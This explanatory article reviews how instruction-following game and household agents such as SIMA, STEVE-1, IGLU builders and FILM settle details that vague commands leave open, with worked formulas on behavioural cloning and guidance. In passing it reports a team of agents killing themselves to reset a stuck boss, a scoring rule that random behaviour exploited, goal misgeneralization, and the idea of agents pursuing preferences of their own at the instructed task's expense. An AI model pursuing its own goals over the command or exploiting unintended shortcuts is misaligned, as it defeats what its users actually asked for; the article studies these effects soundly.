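# How instruction-following game agents fill in vague commands: training habits, guesses about the speaker, or preferences of their own

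## The agents, and what a command can leave open

Instruction-following game agents are programs that control a character in a simulated world and act on commands in ordinary language. Researchers build them to study how a machine can connect words with what it sees and does, and they use video games and simulated homes because mistakes there do little harm. People seldom spell out everything they want, so an agent often has to settle details that its command left open.

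In Minecraft, a game in which players build with cubic blocks, a builder agent is told to put a tower in a corner. The board has four corners, and the agent walks to one of them and stacks its blocks there without comment. Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher (2024), in *Nebula*, use this command to illustrate how an instruction can have several correct outcomes, since a tower in any of the four corners would do. If the agent makes the same kind of choice whenever a command leaves the corner open, that choice is a *default*, which is what an agent regularly does about a matter that its command leaves open. One tower is not enough to establish a default, but ten towers built from different starting points might be.

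### How the agents see, act and learn

Each agent chooses its actions with a *policy*, a trained function that takes in the agent's view of the world and the words of the command. Engineers train policies in two main ways.

*Behavioural cloning* means training a policy, π, to predict the actions humans took in recorded play. The network receives what the player saw, o, and the command, c, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the key the player pressed, a. Training thus raises the sum of log π(a | o, c) over all recorded moments. This sum does not distinguish between what the command required and what the player added.

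In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions, a scoring rule gives it reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. This method needs no recordings of the right action. If two choices always earn the same reward, the reward doesn't push the agent toward either.

SIMA, short for Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent, plays commercial video games using the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version, SIMA 1, in March. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, report that it receives the image on the screen and a line of text but has no access to the game's internal state. They trained it by behavioural cloning on human play in more than ten environments, including the Viking survival game Valheim and the space game No Man's Sky. Most of its commands,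 such as "collect carbon" and "go to your ship", take less than about ten seconds to carry out. SIMA 1 could not answer in words, so when a command left something open, it could respond only with the keyboard and mouse.

Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), can talk. The SIMA Team built it around Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model from Google's Gemini family, and trained it mostly on human play, then further with reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 watches the game as video and writes text, which software converts into key presses, mouse movements, speech to the user or private reasoning. The SIMA Team also lists, among the agent's abilities, asking the speaker to clarify what a command left open before it acts.

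DeepMind does not appear to have announced a SIMA 3 by October 2026. Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* still refers simply to SIMA, as an agent that could be trained in the explorable worlds Genie 4 generates. The most similar system from 2026 also comes from DeepMind but works quite differently. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon at the end of the game, and the agents did so in 27 hours and 14 minutes. They play by writing short programs, running them and reading the text that comes back, and they never look at the screen. Their response to an open command is therefore weak evidence about an agent that acts on screen images.

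Household agents work in simulated kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for this family with a set of tasks for comparing systems. An ALFRED agent sees the room from its own position and receives a one-line goal, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker", along with step-by-step instructions. It has thirteen actions. Five move its body or its gaze, seven handle objects (pick up, open, slice and so on), and one, Stop, ends the episode. To handle an object, the agent must also mark that object's pixels in the image, so it has to choose a particular mug even when the goal mentions only "a mug".

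The first ALFRED agents learned by imitating a planning program that had complete knowledge of each room. The program produced 8,055 demonstrations, averaging fifty actions each. Paid workers then watched the demonstrations on video and wrote instructions for a "smart robot" to follow, with at least three workers per demonstration.

The Minecraft builders come from a two-player task in which an *architect* gives instructions and a *builder* places the blocks. According to *BAP v2* (2025), only the architect sees the target structure in the human version, and researchers have collected 509 conversations between pairs of human players. IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding), a pair of research competitions, put a trained agent in the builder's place. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguished a silent builder, which has to act on whatever instructions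 it receives, from an interactive one, which may ask questions. *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022) gave the builder a small image from its own viewpoint, its position, its stock of blocks, the dialogue and a full map of a building zone 11 cells wide, 11 deep and 9 high. The builder could walk, jump, turn its camera, choose among six colours, and place or break blocks.

The organisers used reinforcement learning to train their own example builders, which did not have to interpret language. The 2021 agent learned to build one fixed L-shape of five blocks and never received the conversation. The 2022 agent received the target as a grid of blocks instead of a description. Entrants had to work out how to turn words into blocks themselves. Chaturvedi and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model, Nebula, on the human conversations to predict what the human builder did next.

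Whether people gave a command before or after the behaviour it describes matters for defaults. ALFRED's workers described demonstrations that already existed. For SIMA, some people played freely and the matching instructions came afterwards, while others worked in pairs, with one player giving the other live instructions. In the 2022 IGLU collection, a player extended a half-finished structure according to their own idea, then wrote instructions for rebuilding it. Someone who writes a command after the fact has a particular outcome in mind and may leave out whatever seems obvious or unimportant, but the recording still contains a specific corner, colour and number of blocks.

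### What a command can leave open

A command is *underspecified* when several outcomes would satisfy it, or when it does not make clear what outcome the speaker wants. Often it does not identify which object to act on. "Lift the cube" is a test command for SIMA 2, and in a room with two cubes the agent has to lift one of them. Adding an adjective identifies the cube, as in SIMA 1's "lift the green cube", provided only one cube is green.

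The tower command leaves the location open. *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents* (2024), like *Nebula*, contains commands that leave details out. In one exchange, a human architect asks a language-model builder to place a stone on the ground. The builder puts a blue block at the centre of the floor and only then asks what colour the block should be and where it should go. In another, the architect asks for a diagonal line of blocks, again without naming a colour, and the builder places six blue ones. Blue may be the builder's default, but two exchanges are too few to establish that.

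Researchers have scored the details a command leaves open in opposite ways. The usual measure for builders trained on the human conversations compares the colour and coordinates of every block with the human builder's choice. A tower built in a different corner from the human's gets no credit, which Chaturvedi and colleagues consider a fault in the measure. The 2021 IGLU environment instead shifted and rotated the agent's structure to find its best match with the target, so a correct structure earned the reward wherever it stood in the zone.

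A command can also leave the quantity open. SIMA 1's tests in Valheim include "collect wood", which could mean one piece or a full load. According to the SIMA Team, these tests counted a task as done when the relevant text first appeared on the screen. One piece was therefore enough, and an agent that wanted to fill its bag would have scored no better than one that picked up a single piece.

A command can also leave open when to stop. "Go ahead" gives no end point, and an agent can finish a job and carry on. The 2021 IGLU measure scored each episode at its best moment, so a builder lost nothing by continuing past a finished structure. Kiseleva and colleagues found that this favoured behaviour such as acting uniformly at random. In 2022 they scored the final state instead and gave the builder a separate action for ending the episode. The SIMA Team made a similar change by limiting, in some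 of SIMA 2's tests, how many actions the agent may take once the task is complete.

A command can also fix the outcome and leave the manner open. "Go to the campfire" doesn't specify a route or a pace. The instructions to the Gemini 4 Argon team explicitly allowed any means within the rules of the game's survival mode. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents deliberately jumped into the void and died, because death would return them to their beds and leaving the region empty would reset the dragon. Human players use the same shortcut as a way out, but a person hearing "defeat the dragon" for the first time would be unlikely to think of it as part of the request.

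Sometimes a command leaves the goal itself open. The SIMA Team gave SIMA 2 a sketch of a tree and told it to find an object of that kind and "interact with it in an appropriate way". SIMA 2 found a tree and chopped it down. That is a reasonable reading of "appropriate" in a survival game, although walking up to the tree and inspecting it would also have fitted the command. The scene can also suggest a goal. Abi Raad and colleagues point out that an agent in front of a knife, a cutting board and a carrot may work out from the scene alone that it should cut the carrot. They recommend test scenes that allow many actions.

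Finally, speakers almost never list the things they want left alone. Many of SIMA 1's tests contain distractor objects. The command mentions only the target, but an agent that interacts with a distractor fails at once, even if it would have reached the target a moment later. In ALFRED, an agent whose task is to clean an apple and put it in the refrigerator may slice the only apple in the room. The simulator can't undo the cut, so the agent can no longer complete the task.

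These gaps differ in what they concern and in how the wording produces them. It helps to distinguish vagueness, ambiguity and omission.

A *vague* expression has no sharp boundary. One of the IGLU instructions asks for a column five blocks tall "in about the middle", which gives an exact height but only a vague place. On a floor of 11 by 11 cells, a cell next to the exact middle surely counts as about the middle and a cell at the edge surely doesn't, but there is no particular cell in between at which the description stops being true.

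An *ambiguous* command has several distinct readings. The architect in *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents* asks the builder to repeat the blue diagonal from the other corners "in different colours". That could mean one colour for each new line, or a mixture of colours within every line. Each reading is clear, but they lead to different structures.

*Omission* is a simpler kind of gap. "Build a tower of 5 blocks", an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, doesn't give a colour or a place. They use "underspecified" only for gaps such as "in a corner" and call "towards the centre" vague. In the broader sense, a command with any of the three kinds of gap is underspecified.

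How much a default reveals about an agent depends on what the command leaves open. If the command omits a colour, any colour the agent uses is consistent with it. If the command is ambiguous, the speaker usually had one reading in mind, so the agent's choice may be a misunderstanding. A vague command often has a safe choice, such as the exact middle, and an agent that always takes it reveals little about itself. Omissions with several equally good options, like the four corners, are the most informative, because the command gives no reason to choose one over another.

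### Four explanations of the same tower

Suppose the builder puts its tower in the nearest corner nine times out of ten. One explanation is that the policy learned this habit from its training data, in which human builders usually took the nearest corner. Another is *speaker inference*, in which the agent estimates what this speaker probably wants in this situation. An architect who doesn't name a corner probably has no favourite and would like the tower soon.

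The agent might also have a preference of its own. This is a strong claim. Under a workable definition, an agent prefers an outcome if it tends towards that outcome across commands and settings, pursues it by varied means, and gives up some success at the instructed task to reach it.

The remaining explanation is accident. The design of the network may make nearby things easier to act on, whatever the training data contain, or the leaning may come from the particular training run. A network starts with random weights and usually meets its data in random order, and the *seed* is the random number that fixes both. Two runs that differ only in their seed can reach the same skill and still behave differently where neither the data nor the reward decides the matter. Kiseleva and colleagues averaged the rewards of their 2021 builders over three runs, which is sensible for measuring skill. Because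 position did not affect the reward, though, the average cannot show whether the three agents built in three different spots. (Researchers also use "seed" for the number that generates a game world. The fifteen seeds per Minecraft task in SIMA 2's tests are starting configurations of the game, not separately trained agents.)

Nine towers in the nearest corner fit all four explanations. The agent could be copying players who were in a hurry, guessing what the speaker would want, or acting on its own preference for short walks, or its network may happen to respond most strongly to whatever is close. Another hundred towers built under the same conditions would be stronger evidence that the agent defaults to that corner, but wouldn't show why. The explanations can also overlap. The human builders in the recordings were often guessing what their architects wanted, so an agent that copies them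 may seem considerate without estimating anything about its current architect. To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to change the recordings, the speaker, how hard the favoured corner is to reach, or the random seed, and then see whether the agent builds somewhere else.

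## The view that defaults are habits of the training data

Explaining the nearest-corner tower as a habit requires the fewest assumptions. The builder only has to repeat what the players in its recordings did. It doesn't have to estimate what its architect wants or prefer short walks. The *training prior* is the distribution of goals and actions in those recordings. On this view, a default is the part of the training prior that the command doesn't override.

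### Why cloning fills a gap with frequencies

Suppose ten recordings start from the same board and the same command, "build a tower in a corner", and the player walks to the nearest corner in seven of them. If the policy gives the nearest corner a probability p, cloning maximizes the average log-probability 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. A policy that always went to the nearest corner would score much worse, because log(1 − p) falls without limit as p approaches 1. With any number of options, a policy scores highest when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

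It helps to write the policy as a mixture over the goals a player might have had:

π(a | o, c) = Σ_g p(g | o, c) π(a | o, g)

As before, a is the action, o the agent's view and c the command. The letter g is a goal, such as a tower in one particular corner. The first factor is the probability of each goal given the scene and the command, and the second describes how someone with that goal acts. The formula assumes that the wording affects the action only through the goal. It describes only how the policy behaves, so the network need not contain anything like a list of goals.

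Bayes' rule separates the contribution of the command from that of the scene:

p(g | o, c) ∝ p(c | o, g) p(g | o)

The term p(c | o, g) is how often people give command c when the goal is g. If the command fits every goal equally well, this term is the same for all of them and drops out. That leaves p(g | o), the frequency of each goal in such scenes, so the policy does what the recorded players tended to do there. A partly informative command has the same effect on a smaller set of goals. For example, "in a corner" rules out the middle of the board but leaves the relative frequencies of the four corners unchanged.

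This works only if people say "in a corner" equally often whichever corner they mean, and they may not. Architects might say "the far left corner" when they want that one, and just "a corner" when they mean the one beside the builder. The bare phrase would then tend to mean the nearest corner, and a cloned policy would learn that. The habit view can accommodate this, since the policy would still be following a frequency in the data, but the relevant frequency is how often people built in each corner after hearing those words, not how often they built there overall. A policy with this habit has also learned something about how people talk, which makes it harder to distinguish from one that estimates what the speaker wants.

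Sometimes the scene alone nearly determines the goal. In the scene with the knife, the cutting board and the carrot, p(g | o) is close to 1 for cutting the carrot, so a cloned agent would probably cut it after any vague command, or with no command at all.

A modest frequency in the training data can also produce what looks like a firm default. If an agent that samples from its policy goes to the nearest corner seven times in ten, one that always takes the most probable action will go there every time. The agent also chooses again at every step. After three steps towards a corner, the builder's view resembles that of recorded players heading there, most of whom carried on, so the builder is likely to carry on too.

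### SIMA 1 without its commands

SIMA 1 provides a direct measure of habit because its developers trained a version that never received a command. The measure depends on how they made the ordinary version.

Some of its training commands were labels that people wrote after playing freely. *SIMA 2*, which used data collected in the same way, notes that such labels are "not causally tied to the player's intent". For instance, a player might chop down a tree on the way to a spaceship, and the label for the whole stretch might read "go to your ship". A policy trained to imitate that recording learns that going to the ship can include chopping down a tree.

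Abi Raad and colleagues then filtered out low-quality play and adjusted how much each game and each collection counted in training. The training prior is therefore how often people do things in the filtered and reweighted data, rather than how often they do them whenever they play these games.

The policy combined networks pretrained on images and video with networks trained from scratch. It kept a memory of earlier moments and produced eight actions at a time. Its training combined behavioral cloning with predicting whether the goal was complete.

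SIMA's developers trained and tested an agent without language input, the *no-language ablation*, to see how far "simple language-agnostic behavioral priors" could explain SIMA's performance. The agent did very badly across the seven environments that had tests. On an additional set of tasks in No Man's Sky, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA and 60% for experienced human players.

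An agent without commands can succeed only when its habits happen to match the request. The No Man's Sky tasks ranged from "walk forward", which many habits would satisfy, to using a visor to identify new animals. The 11% success rate therefore measures how often habit and request matched, and probably understates how much of SIMA's behaviour comes from habit. Abi Raad and colleagues take the poor result as a sign that their tasks really test language. That is fair, but most of those tasks have a clear target, whereas the habit view concerns what a command leaves open. The agent was presumably doing something in the other 89% of cases too, and a description of what it did would be more useful for studying defaults than the score.

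Some of the human experts failed because they did something unnecessary first, such as opening the starship menu when asked to recharge the mining beam. The judges had instructions to fail any episode in which irrelevant actions came before the task. These players had also helped collect SIMA's data, so the recordings probably contain similar detours that cloning could copy. The success rates don't show whether SIMA picked up this particular detour.

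The no-language agent is also a different network from SIMA, and the developers trained it only once, compared with three times for SIMA. Its behaviour is good evidence of what cloning produces without language, but weaker evidence of how SIMA handles a loose command, because a network that has always had commands may organise its habits differently.

Habits can carry over to games that the agent has never played. Abi Raad and colleagues also trained agents on all but one of their environments and tested them on the one left out. These agents could often grab an object of a given colour, because colours mean the same thing in every game and most games use the left mouse button to pick things up. A default in a new game may therefore come from what was common in other games, and someone who looked only at recordings of the new game would not find its source.

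### STEVE-1 and the pull of prior behaviour

In SIMA 1, a single network handles both factors of the mixture. STEVE-1, a Minecraft agent, has a separate network for each, which makes it easier to see where habit enters. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built it from VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that had learned to play from 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos on the web, together with estimates of the players' key presses and mouse movements. VPT in this form takes no commands, and Lifshitz and colleagues describe its default as running around and exploring.

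The developers then taught the policy to pursue visual goals. They cut recordings into stretches of up to about ten seconds and treated the end of each stretch as the goal of the actions before it. They represented the goal with MineCLIP, a model that converts short video clips and text into comparable lists of numbers. Cloning on these stretches taught the policy to act as players had shortly before reaching such an ending. The developers removed the goal from the input with a probability of 0.1, so the same network also learned to act without one.

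STEVE-1 learned what to do without a goal from the players in its new training data. Of the 54 million frames, 39 million came from paid players whom OpenAI had asked to build a house or obtain a diamond pickaxe, and the other 15 million came from VPT models playing on their own. STEVE-1's goal-free habits therefore come from people pursuing those two tasks and from VPT, whose own habits were trained into the model a second time.

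A second network turns text into a visual goal. (Lifshitz and colleagues call this network the "prior", which is not the training prior discussed here.) With y for the text, z for the visual goal and τ for the resulting stretch of play, the whole agent is

p(τ | y) = p(z | y) p(τ | z)

For each command, the text network draws one z at random from the goals it has learned to associate with those words. It learned these associations from 2,000 hand-labelled clips and extra pairs that the developers produced automatically. A loose phrase becomes a single concrete goal before the policy acts on it. "Get food" might become a goal resembling a clip of a player hitting a cow or one of a wheat harvest, and the policy receives no information about the other goals the words allowed.

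The text network also lacks the scene as an input. STEVE-1 uses p(z | y) rather than the mixture's p(g | o, c), so it could produce a cow goal in a place with no cows. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that adding the scene as an input might improve the network. Currently, a STEVE-1 default can come from the text-clip pairs or from the recorded play, and an experimenter could change one without changing the other.

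They found that even with a goal in place, the policy often "simply acts according to its prior behavior". VPT's developers had noticed the same thing when they gave text commands to an earlier version. The habit view requires habit to take over only where a command leaves something open, but here the policy sometimes followed habit despite a clear command. The same habits probably also influence how it fills in the details of a vague command.

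The wording of a command also affected how much dirt STEVE-1 collected. It collected an average of 9.2 blocks after "get dirt", which doesn't give an amount, and 26.7 after a longer command that repeated the request in several forms and included "gather a ton of dirt". The lower number is in effect a default quantity. But the longer command may have helped mainly by producing a clearer visual goal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming an amount.

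### Subtracting the habit

To weaken this pull, Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed *classifier-free guidance* from image generation. At run time, the agent computes its policy with and without the command, then shifts the policy further in the direction the command moved it. SIMA 1 uses the same method.

The ratio π(a | o, c) / π(a | o) shows how much the command has raised the probability of an action. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(c | o, a), the probability that someone who took this action in this scene was following this command. Guidance multiplies the policy by this ratio again, raised to a power λ:

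π_λ(a) ∝ π(a | o, c) × [π(a | o, c) / π(a | o)]^λ

Taking logarithms gives

log π_λ(a) = (1 + λ) log π(a | o, c) − λ log π(a | o) + constant

The network's raw outputs, or logits, are log-probabilities up to a constant, so the agent can do this by subtraction. At λ = 0 nothing changes. As λ rises, the agent favours actions the command makes more likely than usual and avoids actions it would have taken anyway.

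A hypothetical Minecraft agent usually chops wood when it has no command. When told to "get food", it is most likely to hunt, but it still chops wood fairly often.

| Action | No command | "Get food", λ = 0 | "Get food", λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Dig | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Hunt | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

At λ = 1, each action's weight is the square of its probability with the command, divided by its probability without one. This gives 0.09 / 0.6 = 0.15 for chopping, 0.01 / 0.3 ≈ 0.03 for digging and 0.36 / 0.1 = 3.6 for hunting. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 3.78, gives the probabilities in the last column. The subtraction has to use logits because using the probabilities themselves would give 1.1 for hunting and −0.1 for digging, which are not valid probabilities.

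Guidance can strengthen only what a command expresses. If the command is empty, π(a | o, c) equals π(a | o), so their ratio is 1 for every action, the guidance term vanishes, and the agent chops with probability 0.6 for any λ.

The same reasoning applies to a single detail that the command leaves open. Suppose that without a command the agent is three times as likely to head for the near corner as for the far one, and that "build a tower in a corner" makes both more likely by the same factor. The odds with the command are still 3 to 1. Guidance changes them to 3^(1+λ) / 3^λ, which is also 3. The agent becomes much more likely to build in some corner, but its habit of choosing the near one doesn't get stronger or weaker.

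That exactness is fragile. Suppose the word "corner" happens to occur slightly more often in recordings of the far corner, so that the command lowers the odds of the near corner from 3:1 to 2:1. At λ = 5, the odds become 2^6 / 3^5, or about 0.26. The agent then heads for the far corner nearly four times as often as for the near one, even though the command doesn't specify the far corner and most players still went to the near one. A guided agent's default can therefore be the opposite of the habit in its data, because guidance amplifies even accidental associations between words and actions. Any comparison of a default with the training frequencies should at least include a run at λ = 0.

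STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood with guidance as without it (λ = 0), and it performed best with λ between about 5 and 7. In a separate comparison at λ = 3, guidance doubled or tripled what the agent collected but had little effect on how far it travelled. This fits the habit view well, since VPT runs around by default and there is little habit to subtract when the goal is to travel. Guidance may also have had little effect on distance because travelling is easy, as Lifshitz and colleagues suspect.

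SIMA 1 did noticeably worse without guidance in the three research environments where its developers made the comparison, but it still clearly outperformed the no-language agent. So the unguided policy responded to its commands, but it also kept enough of its general habits that subtracting them helped.

### Recent agents that act without a command

Most reports on game agents give success rates for commands, and few describe what an agent does without a command. *Lumine* (2025) comes closest to doing so among recent reports. Its developers recorded people playing the open-world fantasy game Genshin Impact, removed most of the idle time, and trained a model, Lumine-Base, on the remaining 1,731 hours, almost all of which were images and actions without labels. Lumine-Base readily interacted with nearby objects, characters and enemies, but had difficulty when a task required it to break its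 "behavioral inertia", for example by travelling to a particular place.

We would expect this from the mixture formula, because whatever is nearby dominates p(g | o) and a distant destination hardly features in it. The developers' remedy is consistent with this explanation. They looked for moments when players had switched from one activity to another, and had a language model write instructions for those moments. The scene is then a poor guide to what comes next, so the policy has to rely on the instruction. In a version that saw only one frame at a time, the extra training raised success on simple tasks by 61% over the base model. After a fight, the base model tended just to move forward, while the new one looked for the treasure chest that the fight had unlocked.

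The observations about Lumine-Base are informal, and its training included a small amount of instruction data so that the developers could test it with commands. The observations still describe its defaults, which the SIMA 1 ablation does not do.

*Lumine* also comes close to testing a loose command. The developers told their agents only to complete the main storyline mission, which has five parts, and gave each agent three attempts at each part. The agent that had learned to follow instructions succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts. It typically failed when a puzzle or an enemy drew it off course and it began to wander. A version that also wrote short thoughts as it played succeeded in 14. Each new thought replaced the original command, so this agent regularly gave itself a narrower one.

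Standing still is a default that engineers can shape directly through the data. Lumine's developers removed 95% of idle actions for most of the training, then left them in during the last stage so that the agent could learn to wait. Lifshitz and colleagues also filtered out moments without any action. SIMA 2's developers instead included moments of inactivity after the end of a task, so that the agent would stay where it was. None of these is a controlled comparison, but all three teams chose their data on the assumption that an agent learns from its recordings when to stand still.

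SIMA 2 is a less pure case of cloning than SIMA 1. Before game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the game tasks, so SIMA 2's ability to act comes almost entirely from that training. But the training included reinforcement learning, which rewarded SIMA 2 for completing tasks and sometimes for following instructions closely, so some of its defaults could have arisen through practice.

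Other agents from 2026 play without commands by design. *Cortex* (2026) describes its agent for the shooting game Quake as a case of "unconditional low-level imitation". Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, cloned play from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On games it had not seen, their model achieved up to 52% more success, in relative terms, than models trained from scratch. Everything an agent does without a command is in a sense a default, but these results measure skill, not which of several goals the agent tends to choose. They do show that a cloned agent can be competent without commands, which SIMA 1's 11% might seem to rule out.

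*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) removes human habits from the training data. A coding agent writes small games and a scripted teacher for each, and the policy learns by cloning the teacher's successful runs. If a game contains two equally good targets and the script always picks the first in its list, the policy can learn a default that no player ever had. This default would still be a habit of the training data, but it would be unusually easy to trace because a researcher could find the rule in the script and change it.

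### What the frequencies leave open

p(g | o) is a frequency in scenes like the present one, but the formula doesn't specify which scenes count as alike. This matters when an agent meets a scene that isn't in its recordings. Suppose most builders chose the nearest corner, which was always on their left. "Go to the nearest corner" and "go to the left corner" then fit the recordings equally well, and a policy that learned either rule would get the same cloning score. On a new board where the nearest corner is on the right, the two policies would build in different places. Experiments that teach agents new words include such choices on purpose.

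STEVE-1 makes mistakes that look like habits of its training data. When the goal was a video of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal of any kind and punched it. Lifshitz and colleagues relate this to *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. They also found that the error became less common with more data. A version with less training, told to look up and punch a tree for wood, often looked into the air and punched nothing, while a later version walked to a tree first. People presumably walked up to trees before punching them throughout the recordings, but counting how often they did so would not have shown how much training the agent needed to do the same.

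The habit view can also be too flexible. *Lumine* describes a base model that readily interacts with nearby characters. Elsewhere it reports that a model without the first stage of training did slightly better at tasks involving those characters, and attributes this to recordings in which players walk past them. Both remarks may be correct, since players do both things. But if the recordings can explain both an agent that stops to talk and one that walks by, the habit view must also specify when each habit takes over in order to predict what an agent will do.

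A closer match to the recordings also doesn't guarantee more human-like results. Abi Raad and colleagues measured how well their agents predicted people's actions in held-out recordings. Beyond the most basic skills, this was at most weakly related to how well the agents played. An agent can match people at nearly every step and still end up somewhere they wouldn't, because a small deviation takes it to a scene the recordings don't cover, where it has to choose its next action.

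The network makes a difference too. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from more than 8,300 hours of human play and studied how its causal reasoning changed with the size of the model and the amount of data. Roughly, a policy reasons causally if it acts on what made the player act and not on something that merely happened at the same time. Lumine's developers trained a smaller and a larger model on the same recordings. After about 1,200 hours of play, the smaller model kept improving at predicting the players' actions but became less successful at tasks, while the larger one improved at both. The players' habits were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the networks, either from their size or from what they had learned before they were trained on the game.

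## How household agents complete a task from a one-line goal

The game agents learned mostly from people, who play in different ways. ALFRED's demonstrations vary much less because a planning program produced all of them from seven types of task. Once an agent has identified the type, it can fill in most of what a one-line goal leaves out by following the usual steps for that type. The agent still relies on its training data for the missing details, but it infers them from the type of task instead of one action at a time.

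### Seven types of task

In ALFRED's simplest tasks, the agent puts an object somewhere, puts two objects of the same kind somewhere, or stacks an object on something movable, such as a plate, and puts the stack somewhere. In other tasks, it cleans, heats or cools an object before placing it. In the remaining type, it examines an object under a lamp.

For each task, Shridhar and colleagues chose a type, an object, a destination and a room, such as heating a potato and leaving it on the counter of a particular kitchen. They made 2,685 such combinations, using 58 kinds of object, 26 kinds of receptacle (anything that can hold an object) and 120 rooms. The planner demonstrated each combination three times, with the agent and the objects starting in different places. The potato's position therefore changes from one demonstration to the next, but the planner always heats it in the microwave.

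Workers wrote 25,743 directives for these demonstrations, each pairing a goal line with detailed steps, so Shridhar and colleagues could test how much each kind of language helped. They trained versions of a network that takes the words and images as input and predicts the next action. A run succeeds only if every required condition holds at the end, for example that a potato slice is hot and a hot slice is on a counter. Partial credit is the share of conditions met.

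| Language the agent received | Success, familiar rooms | Conditions met, familiar rooms | Success, new rooms | Conditions met, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Goal line only | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step instructions only | 2.7% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Both | 2.1% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

The goal line made almost no difference. In familiar rooms, the success rates with and without it were 0.1% and 0.2% of 1,533 test runs, a gap of only a run or two. Step-by-step instructions helped in familiar rooms but not much in new ones, where people succeeded 91% of the time. These results are now mainly of historical interest. With scores this low, we can't tell whether a network failed to understand the goal or understood it but couldn't find the object it needed.

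A second test tells us more about habit. Shridhar and colleagues moved the agent along a demonstration up to a certain point, then let the network take over for the next part of the task. When that part was heating something, the version without language scored 87% in familiar rooms and 86% in new ones, about the same as the version with language (85% and 88%). An agent standing at a microwave with a potato doesn't need anyone to tell it what comes next. Language helped more when the agent had to go somewhere. In familiar rooms, the network scored 49% at this with language and 28% without it. (These scores also penalise detours.)

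### How a goal line becomes a plan

*FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) relies on the regularity of these tasks. Its agent is *modular*, with separate components for language, mapping, searching and movement. The language component uses several copies of BERT, a language model that can be trained to sort text into categories. One copy assigns the goal line to one of the seven task types. Others identify the object, its final receptacle and any movable container, such as the cup in "put a knife in a cup on the table", and determine whether to slice the object.

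The type corresponds to the goal g in the mixture formula and has only seven possible values before the details are added. The classifier has to choose one of the seven even when a command fits several or none.

A template then supplies the steps. Min and colleagues wrote the seven templates by hand in less than 20 minutes, after looking at seven training episodes. They report that these templates cover all of the roughly 20,000 training episodes.

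One example goal in ALFRED is "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker". If FILM interprets it correctly, it identifies the task type as clean-and-place, the object as a mug and the receptacle as the coffee machine. With these values, the template has the agent pick up the mug, put it in the sink, turn the tap on and then off, pick up the mug again and put it in the coffee machine.

Next, the agent has to find a mug. FILM uses its camera images to build a top-down map of the room. If there is a mug on the map, the agent goes to the closest one. Otherwise, a search component uses the large furniture on the map to estimate where a mug is likely to be. It divides the room into an 8 by 8 grid, gives each square a probability, and draws one at random to search. If the agent hasn't found a mug after 25 steps, the component draws again. Min and colleagues trained this component on the positions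 of objects in ALFRED's training rooms.

| Detail the command leaves open | What FILM does | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look for a mug | Goes to a place drawn from the search estimates | Object positions in the training rooms |
| Whether to look in closed cupboards | Doesn't open them to search | The template has no such step |
| Which mug to take | Takes the closest one on the map | A rule in the program |
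| Where to rinse it | Uses a sink | The template |
| How long to run the water | Turns the tap on, then off | The template |
| When to stop | Finishes after the last step | The template |

Only the choice of where to search comes directly from frequencies in the training data. People decided the rest, although the templates, which Min and colleagues wrote in 20 minutes, follow the data closely because they are based on the demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the templates with a network that had learned its steps from ALFRED's annotations, success in new validation rooms fell only from 20.10% to 18.03%. The network had probably learned much the same sequences as those in the templates.

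Agents can now do almost as well with the goal line alone as with step-by-step instructions added. In new test rooms, FILM completed 24.46% of tasks from the goal line alone and 26.49% when it also received the instructions. The template already contained most of the information in the instructions.

### Where to search, and which mug

Inoue and Ohashi (2022), in *Prompter*, kept FILM's language component but took the search places from a different source. They asked GPT-Neo, a language model trained on general text, how likely it was that each object would be found at each landmark, such as a sink or a table. Prompter combines these answers with its map:

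p_x(t) = Σ_l p_x(t | l) p_x(l)

Here p_x(t) is the probability that the target t is at position x, p_x(l) is the probability that landmark l is there, and p_x(t | l) is the language model's estimate of how likely the target is to be at that landmark. If Prompter looks for a mug near the sink, it does so because of how people write about mugs and sinks, whereas FILM would look there because of where the mugs were in its training rooms.

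This difference hardly affects the scores. In new validation rooms, Prompter succeeded 50.18% of the time with the language model's estimates, 50.67% with FILM's trained search component and 48.21% when it searched at random. Inoue and Ohashi point out that ALFRED's rooms are too small for inefficient searching to hurt an agent's score. Researchers who want to know where an agent looks by default would have to record the first few places it searches, since agents with very different habits can get the same score.

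Min and colleagues retrained FILM's search component with four more seeds, and the success rate from the one-line goal varied little, from 23.48% to 25.51%. Like the IGLU builders' averaged rewards, these figures can't show whether the agents first looked for the mug in the same place.

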